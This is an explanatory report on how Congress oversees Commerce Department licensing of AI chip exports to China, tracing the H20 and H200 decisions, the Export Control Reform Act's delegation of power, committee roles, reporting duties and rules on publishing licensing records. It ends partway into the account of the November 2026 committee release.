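# Congressional oversight of AI chip export licensing decisions

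## Who decides whether AI chips may be sold to China, and who in Congress oversees it?

Advanced AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. American firms, chiefly Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, design most of the best ones. To ship these chips to China, a company needs permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a small agency in the US Commerce Department. Congressional oversight is what the House and Senate do to learn about BIS's decisions, question them and, when enough members object, try to change them.

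The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. Congress has delegated much of its control over exports to the executive branch by statute, most recently in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). ECRA covers "dual-use" goods, meaning commercial products that also have military uses; the State Department licenses weapons under a separate system. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, counts four comprehensive dual-use export laws since 1949. The Trump administration was using power delegated by Congress when it let Nvidia sell better chips to China, which some members protested in 2025 and 2026.

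### One application, from filing to decision

If Nvidia wants to sell H200 chips to a Chinese cloud company, it files an application with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that describes the goods, quantity, buyer and intended use. *Part 750* of the bureau's export regulations sets the timetable for processing it. BIS has nine days to check the paperwork and then either act alone or refer the case to other departments, normally State, Defense and Energy. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and must cite the statute and regulation behind any denial it recommends. If a department misses the deadline, it is treated as having no objection.

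When the departments disagree, the case climbs a ladder:

- The Operating Committee takes it first. An appointee of the Commerce Secretary chairs this committee and has 14 days to decide.
- A dissenting department then has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11 days. The appeal needs the signature of a Senate-confirmed official, or of someone acting in such a post.
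- The next appeal, again within five days, goes to the Export Administration Review Board. The Commerce Secretary chairs it, and the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy also vote. It too has 11 days.
- The head of a department that loses there has five days to take the case to the president.

Those periods add up to 90 days, the regulation's limit for settling an application or sending it to the president. An application can take much longer, because the limit doesn't count time BIS spends checking the buyer, waiting for assurances from a foreign government or negotiating changes with the applicant.

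The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can do one of three things with a license application, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. BIS can approve the application, often with conditions on who may use the goods and how. It can deny the application after sending the company a written warning and giving it 20 days to respond. Or it can return the application without action because something is missing or wrong, and the company may file again.

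The applicant learns little beyond the result. A former chair of the Operating Committee, writing for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, explained that a company would not learn what concerns each agency had raised. ECRA's confidentiality rules also keep most of the file from the public.

Congress does not take part in any stage of the licensing decision. For a few exports, the regulation pauses the deadline for reviewing a license application for 30 days while the executive branch notifies congressional committees. These are mainly sales of military significance to countries that the State Department designates as supporters of terrorism. The regulation lists Iran, North Korea and Syria, but not China.

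In the process described so far, career officials run licensing and political appointees seldom intervene. Practice under the second Trump administration seems to have been different. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a spring 2026 Bloomberg article carried by TTNews, draws on interviews with more than 20 people. They said that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every license, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final word. BIS handles more than a hundred licenses a day, and Kessler's predecessors rarely weighed in on individual applications. The sources were anonymous, and a person familiar with the bureau's operations called the account of Lutnick's role false but acknowledged that the administration had taken more control of the agency's work. If the account is even roughly right, Lutnick and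 Kessler are the people for Congress to question about a chip license, and the interagency process matters less than it appears to on paper.

### The decisions Congress objected to

The dispute began with the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to fall just below the performance limits then in force for China. On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to export the H20 to China. BIS can impose such a requirement through a private "is-informed" letter to one company, without publishing a rule. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use (Nvidia 2025).

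In July the administration reversed itself and announced it would allow the sales. BIS began reviewing H20 applications late that month. Managers said on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that by 27 August some Chinese customers had licenses but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. By then investors were asking about the 15 percent of revenue that the US government would take in return for the licenses. An analyst quoted by Venema (2025), in *Nvidia Earnings*, listed this share among the open questions for the company. Whether the government may lawfully take a share of licensed sales is also disputed.

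President Trump took a larger step on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, and that AMD could sell its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Two documents in January 2026, which only make sense together, turned the announcement into law.

The first was a rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January. Until then BIS had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial. The rule replaced this with case-by-case review, in which officials judge each application on its merits, for chips up to roughly the level of the H200. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

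- American customers will not face delays because of the sale;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States;
- the buyer screens its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before they leave.

The easier standard applies only to exports from the United States. Applications to ship chips to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia has its H200s made in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on the way to China to qualify.

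The second document, Proclamation 11002, puts a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips when they enter the United States. Trump signed it on 14 January, and it appears in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It exempts chips for American data centers, research, repairs, startups, consumer products and public agencies, which leaves chips passing through to China among the few obvious targets. It also rules out "drawback", the refund that importers can often claim on goods they later export, so an importer that sends the chips on to China cannot recover the tariff.

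The administration defended the rule on commercial and strategic grounds. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, Kessler argued that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem." David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into building its own. Opponents doubted that the safeguards could work. Khawam cites researchers at the Center for a New American Security who thought the certifications would be very hard to verify once chips were inside China, and he estimates that the 50 percent cap would allow nearly 900,000 H200 equivalents.

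Actual trade has been far below that, largely because of Beijing. In its August 2026 quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) reported that it held licenses for small amounts of H200s, that the Chinese government had restricted the purchases, and that the shipments made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the latest quarter. This weakens any claim that the policy had already transformed China's computing supply by last summer. It also gives little support to the administration's argument that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, since few were buying them.

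The form of these decisions mattered nearly as much for oversight as their content. The government privately notified one company of the April requirement. The July reversal and the December decision began as announcements. Committees had no published rule to examine clause by clause until BIS issued one in January. That rule took effect the same day, without a public comment period, because ECRA exempts such rules from the usual procedure.

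### Which committees have a claim

The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee write export control law, and Congress calls them the committees of jurisdiction. House rules assign export controls to Foreign Affairs, while Senate rules assign them to Banking, along with defense production and other economic controls. Banking also handles the nomination of the under secretary who runs BIS. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a House bill that would let Congress review chip licenses before they are issued, names these two committees as the recipients of the notices.

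The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party gets more press attention but has less formal power. The House created it in 2023 to investigate competition with China, and the Senate has no equivalent. The committee can hold hearings, publish reports and recommend legislation, but it cannot send a bill to the floor.

Other committees have partial claims:

- **Armed Services** writes the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, which often carries measures that would not pass alone. ECRA itself became law inside one. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, and negotiators then dropped it from the final defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.
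- **Appropriations** sets BIS's budget. The bureau received a 23 percent increase for fiscal 2026, most of it for enforcement and little for the staff who process licenses.
- **Intelligence** oversees the agencies whose reporting on Chinese buyers BIS is supposed to consider. The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* puts the Director of National Intelligence among the officials on whom the president must rely.
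- **Finance** in the Senate and **Ways and Means** in the House handle taxes and tariffs. They had little reason to care about chip licenses until the administration attached a tariff to them.
- **Energy and Commerce** has the thinnest claim, a general House mandate over interstate and foreign commerce.

Because so many committees are involved, officials can be asked the same questions several times, and a bill that covers both licensing and tariffs may need the agreement of more than one committee chair.

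### Majority, minority and two-thirds

The majority party holds most of the power within a committee. The chair decides which hearings to hold and which bills get a markup, the session where members amend a bill and vote on it. The majority also controls subpoenas, the legal orders that compel testimony or documents.

In December 2025, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill to ban H200 sales to China outright. It had not received a markup by January 2026, when the Republican chair, Brian Mast, held one for his own milder bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would create a review procedure. The committee approved Mast's bill by 42 votes to 2. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* records that the same members rejected, along party lines, a Democratic amendment that merely declared that H200 sales to China endanger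 national security, which Republicans would not support because it criticized the president's decision.

The minority can write letters, question witnesses, offer amendments and ask for audits. Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, requested the 2025 GAO audit. Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the ranking members (the senior minority members) of Finance and Ways and Means, told Lutnick in a letter of 12 November 2026 that they were opening an investigation into the H200 licenses and the tariff (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They asked him to preserve his records and reminded him of the criminal penalties for destroying them, but they did not ask him to hand anything over and could not have forced him to.

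The timing of that letter probably explains why its requests were modest. Democrats had won both chambers nine days earlier, as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported, but they do not take control until the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Ranking members of the winning party usually become chairs, and a chair can then subpoena any records that Lutnick preserves in November.

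Congress needs more than a majority to enact a law the president opposes. A bill has to pass both chambers, and in the Senate most bills first need 60 votes to end debate. If the president vetoes the bill, two-thirds of those voting in each chamber must vote to override the veto. With every member present, an override takes 290 of 435 votes in the House and 67 of 100 in the Senate, so 146 representatives or 34 senators can block it.

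*What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports early counts that gave Democrats about 255 House seats and at least 54 Senate seats. If they all voted together, they would need up to six Republican senators to end debate on a chip bill, and about 35 House Republicans and up to 13 Republican senators to override a veto.

The 42 to 2 committee vote is only weak evidence that the bill could reach those numbers, even though most of its cosponsors were Republicans. Sacks had attacked the bill, but Mast said he had revised it with technical assistance from the administration, and no Republican on the committee had to vote against a veto. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it dies and its sponsors must start again.

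## What did Congress give away in the Export Control Reform Act, and what did it keep?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the president broad power over exports of dual-use goods, with no expiry date. Every earlier law of this kind had an expiry date, so presidents had to ask Congress to renew the power. Congress kept the right to receive certain reports and notices, but most arrive after officials have made their decisions, and none lets a committee stop a license.

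### The years of expiring laws

Congress gave the president wide control over exports during the Second World War, starting with military equipment in 1940 and adding civilian goods in 1942. It kept extending the power after the war, at first because Europe and East Asia were in ruins and foreign demand was pushing up the price of scarce American goods, and then also because of the Cold War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), the modern system grew out of the three purposes for controls listed in the Export Control Act of 1949: protecting the domestic economy, furthering foreign policy and guarding national security.

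In the 1970s Congress began to miss its deadlines for renewing the export control law. When the law lapsed in 1976, President Ford kept the controls running under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Later presidents used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president restrict foreign trade after declaring a national emergency. The longest gap began in 1994. The system then ran on emergency powers until ECRA passed in 2018, except for about ten months in 2000 and 2001, when Congress revived the Export Administration Act of 1979.

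The emergency was Congress's own failure to renew the law. In a letter to the Speaker of the House, President Bush (2001) described it as a threat "caused by the lapse of the Export Administration Act of 1979." The Congressional Research Service's *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (2002) records that Bush invoked emergency powers three days before the law's brief revival was due to end in August 2001. The arrangement more or less worked, but Commerce's export agents lost their statutory power to make arrests and had to work as special deputy US marshals.

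The expiry date that Congress gave up in 2018 had some value because it gave members a regular occasion to rewrite the law, but these years suggest that it gave them little leverage over the president. When the law lapsed, presidents who wanted export controls declared an emergency and kept them in place. The leverage would probably be weaker still today, because members who object to H200 sales want tighter controls than the president does. If ECRA expired, he could keep the controls he liked under emergency powers and let the others go.

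ECRA also dropped two duties from the 1979 act. Under the old law, foreign policy controls needed renewal every year. To extend them, the administration had to report to Congress on how they would serve US foreign policy or international obligations. The Commerce Secretary also had to testify about them to the committees of jurisdiction at least once a year. The Congressional Research Service lists both duties among the provisions Congress left out in 2018.

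### What the president received

ECRA is in sections 4801 to 4852 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021). Section 4811 states the policy behind the law in ten paragraphs, whose aims can conflict.

Congress included policy statements in ECRA that favor both restriction and trade. It stated that the United States should restrict exports that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country and so harm American security, and that it should preserve its own military superiority. Congress also stated that officials should use controls only after considering the effect on the US economy, and that American companies have to be competitive in world markets for the country to keep its technological lead. It added that controls the United States imposes alone tend to work less well when buyers can easily get the goods elsewhere. Cremean (2026)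 argues that such economic considerations restrain even the part of ECRA that deals with new technologies.

Both sides of the H200 dispute can therefore cite the statute. An official who thinks that sales to China pay for American research can cite the paragraph on competitiveness, and a member of Congress who thinks the chips will end up in Chinese weapons programs can cite the ones on military potential and superiority. An eleventh paragraph allows officials to use the act's authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the other ten. Taken literally, that test would be very demanding, because one objective is to help American forces operate alongside NATO allies, and it is hard to see how any chip sale to China could further it. A more workable reading is that officials must consider all ten objectives, and Congress left the executive branch to decide how much each one counts.

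Congress granted the power in section 4812, under which the president "shall control" exports of items subject to US jurisdiction. This requires the president to have export controls, but it doesn't specify the goods, the countries or how strict the controls must be. One of the more specific duties in the same section is to protect American technology by prohibiting "unauthorized" transfers to foreigners, particularly in countries that may pose a significant threat. But the executive branch also decides what to authorize, so the duty has little force against an administration that has approved a sale.

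Section 4813 gives the daily work to the Commerce Secretary, who must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy but does not need their consent. The Commerce Secretary maintains the list of controlled goods, requires licenses "as appropriate," attaches conditions to them, suspends or revokes them, and creates exceptions "as warranted." The Secretary can also require a license by individual notice, which is the statutory basis for "is-informed" letters like the one Nvidia received in April 2025.

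Congress left most of the standard for judging license applications out of the statute. ECRA contains neither "presumption of denial" nor "case-by-case review"; both are policies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes into its own regulations. The January 2026 rule on H200s therefore needed no vote in Congress, even though some lawyers regarded the old presumption as effectively a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A House bill, *H.R. 8284*, would require the Commerce Secretary to publish the standards and factors that officials should weigh under a presumption of denial, and to send them to the committees of jurisdiction a week before publication. BIS would still choose when to apply the presumption.

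Congress did order Commerce to deny applications in two situations. One concerns activities that would make a material contribution to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or certain related projects. The other, in section 4815(d), concerns exports that would do significant harm to the American defense industrial base, meaning the companies and workers that supply the military. The statute defines that harm in three ways:

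- the export makes an American-made item harder to get for the Defense Department or another agency that is likely to need it for national security;
- it reduces American production of something that came out of federally funded defense research;
- it costs the jobs of people whose skills are needed to keep making such items in the United States.

The three legal tests do little to limit H200 sales. All three concern damage to American suppliers, and the first is hard to apply because Nvidia has the chips made in Taiwan. No clause requires Commerce to deny an ordinary commercial sale because it would strengthen China's conventional forces. That concern appears in the policy statement, where officials can weigh it against exports and jobs.

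### The exemption from ordinary procedure

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires federal agencies to publish proposed rules, take public comments and explain their final choices, and it lets people harmed by a decision challenge it in court. ECRA's section 4821(a) exempts nearly everything officials do under that law from these requirements. The main exception is that companies facing a civil penalty still get a formal hearing.

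For Congress, losing the information in public comments is a more immediate problem than the effect on lawsuits. When an agency takes comments, competitors, researchers and former officials point out flaws in a proposal, and the agency has to answer them in writing. Committee staff can read the comments and responses without asking anyone's permission. They had no such record for the H200 rule.

Congress kept mandatory public comment only for the process of identifying "emerging and foundational technologies," meaning new or basic technologies that are essential to national security. The exemption also leaves in place the Congressional Review Act, which Congress can use to overturn agency rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded in a decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) that even a BIS press release was a rule under that act.

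### What Congress kept

Under the act's broadest reporting duty, the Commerce Secretary must send Congress a report by 31 December each year on how the act worked in the previous fiscal year. Section 4824 lists nine topics for the report, including license processing times, changes to the regulations, enforcement, the effect of controls on American technological leadership, and a summary of approved applications involving "proscribed persons." The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

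The annual report to Congress comes late. The federal fiscal year ends on 30 September, so the H200 rule of January 2026 belongs in the report due on 31 December 2026, more than eleven months after the rule took effect. The report is also general enough that the Secretary could cover all nine of its topics without explaining why BIS approved any particular sale to China.

A more frequent report, due at least every 180 days, covers the work on emerging and foundational technologies. Eight committees receive it, four in each chamber, including those for armed services and intelligence. In the 2018 markup of ECRA, Ed Royce, then chairman of House Foreign Affairs, argued that the act would close gaps that might let "artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductors" reach Beijing. But the report describes the technologies the government has identified and the controls it has placed on them,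 and the list grew slowly. AI chips were not on it in 2021, when the Congressional Research Service found that BIS had used the process for things like software that analyzes satellite images and certain chambers for growing biological material.

Section 4821(c) also requires the president to notify House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking before amending the export regulations, and to explain the reasons. This duty fits the H200 decision best, since BIS carried out that decision by amending the regulations. But the statute sets no minimum notice period, so a notice sent the evening before would seem to satisfy it. The duty also covers only amendments. An is-informed letter or an individual license changes what one company may sell without amending the regulations, so neither requires notice.

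Committees can also ask for licensing records under a confidentiality clause. The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires a yearly report to Congress on applications to export to blacklisted organizations in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

Much of this reflects an older worry that the government was blocking too many sales. The 1969 export law required the administration to tell Congress why it was restricting goods that foreign competitors also sold, and to tell exporters why it had denied their applications. ECRA still entitles applicants to the reason for a denial, but nobody is entitled to the reason for an approval, except in one narrow class of cases where officials must justify the sale to Congress before issuing the license.

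### Thirty days' notice, for the wrong countries

Those cases fall under Section 4813(c), which applies when the Secretary of State has determined that a government has repeatedly supported international terrorism and that the goods could significantly help its military or its ability to support terrorism. The Secretaries of State and Commerce must notify House Foreign Affairs, Senate Banking and Senate Foreign Relations at least 30 days before Commerce issues a license for such an export.

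In the notice, the Secretary of State must describe the goods and their capabilities, say why the buyer wants them and how it plans to use them, and explain why the sale is in the national interest. The Secretary must also analyze how the export would affect the recipient country's military capabilities, the balance of forces in its region and American relations with its neighbors. Members of Congress have been asking much the same questions about H200 chips.

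The 30-day notice requirement does not cover China because the Secretary of State has not designated its government as a sponsor of terrorism. China is under a US arms embargo, which ECRA treats as a separate category with different consequences. Congress used that category to reach China in 2018, when it ordered a review of license requirements for embargoed countries and required licenses for exporting emerging technologies to them. It could have also required the 30-day notice for embargoed countries, but did not.

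For example, suppose one company applies to sell H200s to a cloud firm in Shanghai and another applies to sell them to a firm in Tehran. Suppose also that officials want to approve both, though this is unlikely for Iran.

1. Both companies need a license and file with BIS.
2. BIS and the other departments review both applications, with the same ladder of appeals if they disagree.
3. For Shanghai, officials judge the application case by case if it meets the conditions in the January 2026 rule. For Tehran, they start from controls that rule out nearly all exports.
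4. Once officials agree to approve the Shanghai sale, BIS can issue the license that day, without telling Congress. For the Tehran sale, the two Secretaries must first send their notice, with the State Department's analysis.
5. The Tehran application then waits for 30 days. Members can ask for briefings, hold a hearing or introduce a bill to block the sale.
6. When the 30 days are over, BIS can issue the Tehran license too, even if all three committees have objected.

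Section 4813(c) does not provide for a vote or any special procedure to disapprove a sale. To block one, Congress would have to pass an ordinary law within the month, over a likely veto. Congress could not have written the Act to let a committee cancel the license, because the Supreme Court held that kind of clause, known as a legislative veto, unconstitutional in 1983.

The notice requirement also applies to countries where few militarily significant sales are likely to get far enough to trigger it. In 2021 the Congressional Research Service described antiterrorism controls that prohibited nearly all exports to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Applications to sell AI chips to China, by contrast, do get approved.

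BIS could require prior notice to Congress for chip exports without a new law, as it did in 2022 for certain applications to export semiautomatic firearms (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The threshold was $4 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Introduces Congressional Notification Requirement for Certain Gun Exports* (2022), and the bureau justified the requirement partly because the State Department had previously controlled these weapons. Prior notice is therefore compatible with Commerce licensing in practice. However, BIS could later repeal a requirement it had created by rule, and an administration that wants to sell chips has little reason to adopt one voluntarily.

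### Which words bind

Whether a provision of ECRA is binding depends on its wording, though much of the act reads like a set of orders. "Shall" creates a duty, while "should" and "it is the sense of Congress" express a wish. A phrase such as "as appropriate" can turn a duty into a choice.

| Section of ECRA | Wording | What the executive branch has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4812(a), control of exports | "shall control" | Maintain export controls, with the president choosing most of their content |
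| 4814(c), interagency review | "sense of Congress" | Nothing; Congress would like officials to follow a 1995 executive order |
| 4815(b), processing time | "sense of Congress" | Nothing; Congress would like most decisions within 30 days |
| 4815(d), defense industrial base | "shall provide for" | Assess the harm to American defense suppliers and deny the license if it is significant |
| 4813(c), terrorism-list licenses | "shall notify" | Send the notice at least 30 days before issuing the license |
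| 4821(c), changes to regulations | "shall notify in advance" | Send a notice with reasons, at any time before the change |
| 4824, annual report | "shall submit" | Report on nine topics by 31 December |

The Defense Department can contest a chip license through an escalating series of interagency committees established by an executive order from President Clinton. ECRA requires Commerce to involve other agencies "as appropriate," but for ordinary goods it only recommends the order's procedures, so a president could remove levels of review or change who votes without asking Congress. For emerging and foundational technologies, the act requires Commerce to follow the procedures of that order or a successor order, but a president could write the successor.

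The Congressional Research Service describes ECRA as requiring majority approval among the agencies for licenses on commercial satellites, some jet engine technology and emerging technologies. But under the statute, the interagency Operating Committee "may" decide those matters by majority vote. Congress was apparently trying to stop the Commerce Department from overruling the other agencies, but on a plain reading the law permits a vote and does not require one.

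ECRA's binding requirements also have limits, because the law sets no penalty for an administration that submits a late report or a poorly justified notice. Committees have to notice the failure and use other means to pressure the administration.

Congress has continued to draft discretionary powers for BIS. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) described a bill that would have given BIS authority to control exports of AI systems "without requiring BIS to do so."

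### Was it wise to delegate so much?

Some delegation is unavoidable. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS reviewed 32,993 applications for physical goods in 2019. It approved about 85 percent, denied just over 1 percent, and returned most of the rest to the applicants. No committee could judge that many cases. Khawam argues more generally that export controls require detailed decisions under time pressure, which the executive branch is better placed to make while Congress sets the policy.

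The volume of applications is an argument for delegating only routine licensing. Whether China should have H200s at all is a policy choice, and such choices come up a few times a year. Congress could reserve them for itself and leave the other thirty thousand applications to the executive branch.

Speed is a better argument, and people who want tighter controls should take it seriously because they need speed too. The April 2025 letter stopped H20 sales at once. If the government had been required to publish a proposal and wait for comments, Chinese buyers would have had months to stock up. Delaying a sale does much less harm. If a sale to China waits 30 days while a committee considers it, the exporter loses some time and perhaps an order, but the chips can still be shipped later. Once shipped, they are very hard to get back. This is a reason to let officials tighten controls quickly but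 make them wait before loosening them, a distinction ECRA does not make.

The need for technical judgment is another reason to leave these decisions to the executive branch. Officials must compare a chip's performance with what Chinese manufacturers can produce, and the result may change within a year. Khawam warns that a statutory ban tends to persist through inertia even after the reasons for it have weakened. ECRA lets officials revise the control list without a vote in Congress, and few critics of the H200 policy want Congress to maintain that list itself.

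The argument from secrecy is weaker. License files contain trade secrets and sometimes intelligence about the buyer, which is a good reason to keep them from the public but not much of a reason to keep them from Congress. ECRA already allows a classified annex to the annual report and gives committees a way to obtain confidential license files.

A president who can loosen or tighten controls at will has something to offer in negotiations, and can coordinate with allies whose own rules matter as much as America's. But that freedom also encourages the other side to wait for a better offer. In Khawam's account, the 2025 reversal on the H20 gave Beijing a tactical opening, and it told Chinese companies not to buy the chip, probably in part to press for more advanced ones. By December the administration had agreed to sales of the H200. Nvidia was also lobbying for sales, so the sequence doesn't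 prove that the pressure worked, but it does count against giving the president this much flexibility.

Some defenders of presidential control also make a constitutional argument. A Townhall column against the AI OVERWATCH Act argued that the Constitution gives the executive broad authority in foreign policy and national security, and that Congress should not replace the president's judgment with rigid frameworks. It also objected that the bill would move power from an elected president to permanent officials. That objection is odd because the bill sends notices to committees of elected members, and permanent officials at Commerce already process the licenses.

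Historical research gives the constitutional claim little support. *Foreign Commerce Power*, a law review article based on eighteenth-century British law, the drafting of the Constitution and early American practice, concludes that the Framers intended to give the president no independent constitutional authority to regulate foreign commerce. The H200 rule does not depend on such authority, because ECRA gives BIS all the power it needs. But if the power over chip exports comes only from Congress, then Congress can attach conditions to it or take it back, and a president could object only on political grounds.

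Claussen and Meyer (2024), in *Economic Security and the Separation of Powers*, attribute the shift of power to Congress delegating a great deal and to presidents then describing more and more of foreign commerce as national security, where they claim constitutional powers beyond those Congress gave them. ECRA makes it easier for presidents to describe commerce this way because "national security" is an elastic term. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, finds that BIS relies heavily on the term to add foreign companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, and that the term's scope keeps expanding without clear justification. Her examples are about restrictions, but the H200 decision shows that an administration can also use the term's breadth to justify allowing sales. Kessler and Sacks defended the H200 sales as good for American technological leadership, which ECRA itself treats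 as part of national security.

The most practical objection to ECRA is that Congress can give this power away much more easily than it can get it back. Congress passed the act with ordinary majorities, as part of a defense bill that President Trump signed. To narrow it now, members need either his signature on a limit to his own policy or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. The 1979 act came up for renewal, which gave members a chance to ask for changes. ECRA has no renewal date, so they have to find another bill that the president wants.

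## What licensing records can Congress obtain, and may it publish them?

Under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must give a committee that oversees export controls almost any licensing record it requests, even when Congress cannot change the licensing decision. The committee may publish confidential records only if the full committee determines that keeping them secret is against the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records in October 2021 and again in November 2026, when it disclosed that BIS had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 AI chips to Chinese companies.

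### What the public may not see

ECRA's confidentiality rules are in section 1761(h), which is section 4820(h) in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. FindLaw, a legal reference site, carries the full text. The Commerce Department must withhold from the public whatever companies submit or officials obtain in connection with a license application or an investigation. This covers:

- the application and the license;
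- the decision on the application, "and information pertaining thereto";
- a company's questions about how the rules classify its product, and the official answers;
- evidence from investigations;
- information that other governments provide under international agreements.

Nobody can get licensing records through the Freedom of Information Act, the law people normally use to request federal documents. But the Commerce Secretary can release them after determining that doing so is in the national interest.

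There are decent reasons for this secrecy. AMD could learn from Nvidia's applications which Chinese companies want chips and how many they want. The Chinese government, which has been restricting purchases of the H200, could learn what Chinese companies had tried to order. And exporters who expected their applications to be published would probably tell BIS less about their customers.

### What a committee can ask for

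Those reasons count for less when Congress requests the records. ECRA provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed as authorizing the withholding of information" from Congress or the Government Accountability Office (GAO). An official therefore can't refuse a committee's request on the ground that Nvidia's application is confidential. Congress had the same protection before ECRA under an amendment to the Export Administration Act of 1979, available on GovInfo, that uses nearly the same words.

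Section 1761(h) rules out only one ground for withholding licensing records from Congress. A president could still refuse on other grounds, such as executive privilege, the claim that he may keep his officials' advice confidential.

BIS must make the information available when the chairman or ranking minority member of a committee or subcommittee "of appropriate jurisdiction" requests it. This is an unusual right for the minority. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, can request the file on a sale to Tencent without the consent of Brian Mast, the Republican chairman, but an ordinary member of the committee cannot. The clause sets no deadline for BIS to answer and no penalty for ignoring the request, so a ranking member who gets no reply can do little except complain.

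The act does not define "appropriate jurisdiction" either. House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking clearly have jurisdiction. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which cannot send bills to the floor, has a weaker case. Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the ranking members of the two tax committees, could argue that the 25 percent tariff on the chips gives them a claim to the chips' export licenses. The question matters in practice. *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Mike Turner, a Republican from Ohio, complained in early December 2026 that the House had shut its Intelligence Committee out of its proceedings on the Nvidia sales and that the administration was not sharing information.

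The right covers information that officials obtained "at any time," including license applications, with no exception for applications still under review. Most of the notices and reports that ECRA requires reach Congress after a decision, but a chairman who learned that Nvidia had filed an application could ask to see it immediately. A committee that knows what to ask for therefore has a chance to object before BIS decides.

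The other feature, which helps the department, is that the committee's right extends to information "obtained" under the act. That clearly includes a company's application. But a committee often most wants the memo in which a Commerce official explains why the sale should go ahead. The department wrote that memo, so its lawyers could argue that the department did not "obtain" it. A committee would answer that Congress meant the whole file, since the same section lists license decisions among the information it protects. The text allows both readings.

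### What it takes to publish

Section 1761(h) forbids a committee that receives licensing records, its subcommittees and their members to disclose information "submitted on a confidential basis" unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

Meeks can obtain the Tencent file on his own request, but neither he nor Mast can publish it alone. The committee decides whether to publish, which in practice means its majority decides. When Democrats take over the House in January 2027, they will be able to make that decision without Republican votes.

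A majority that wants to publish can probably meet this standard. The members have to find that secrecy would harm the national interest, but the act doesn't define the national interest or require the committee to consult Commerce or the companies. The restriction may also not apply to totals that BIS calculated itself, which are arguably not something anyone "submitted on a confidential basis." If so, a committee could publish national totals without a determination and would need one only for the names of buyers and the quantities they ordered.

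### Huawei and SMIC, 2021

The committee's October 2021 release covered Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, both of which were on BIS's trade blacklist. Reuters reported at the time that between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS had approved 113 licenses worth about $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's.

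Exporters need a license to sell to a blacklisted company, and BIS can grant one. The numbers the committee released were startling because many people assumed that such a company could buy almost nothing. Without the release, outsiders would have had no good way of knowing how often BIS granted licenses.

The licenses totaled a hundred billion dollars in under six months, but that figure was the maximum that sellers could ship, often over several years, rather than actual trade. Companies have every reason to request permission to ship more than they expect to sell. A dollar total is also a poor measure of danger because it combines licenses for ordinary phone parts with licenses for chipmaking equipment. The period covered the end of the first Trump administration and the start of Biden's, so the totals could not show which administration had been more lenient.

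### The release of 19 November 2026

The second release was far more specific. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called it the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history, and nobody seems to have disputed that. Nvidia was already under heightened scrutiny in Washington. A Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), linked that scrutiny to news about the company's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an alleged Chinese spy.

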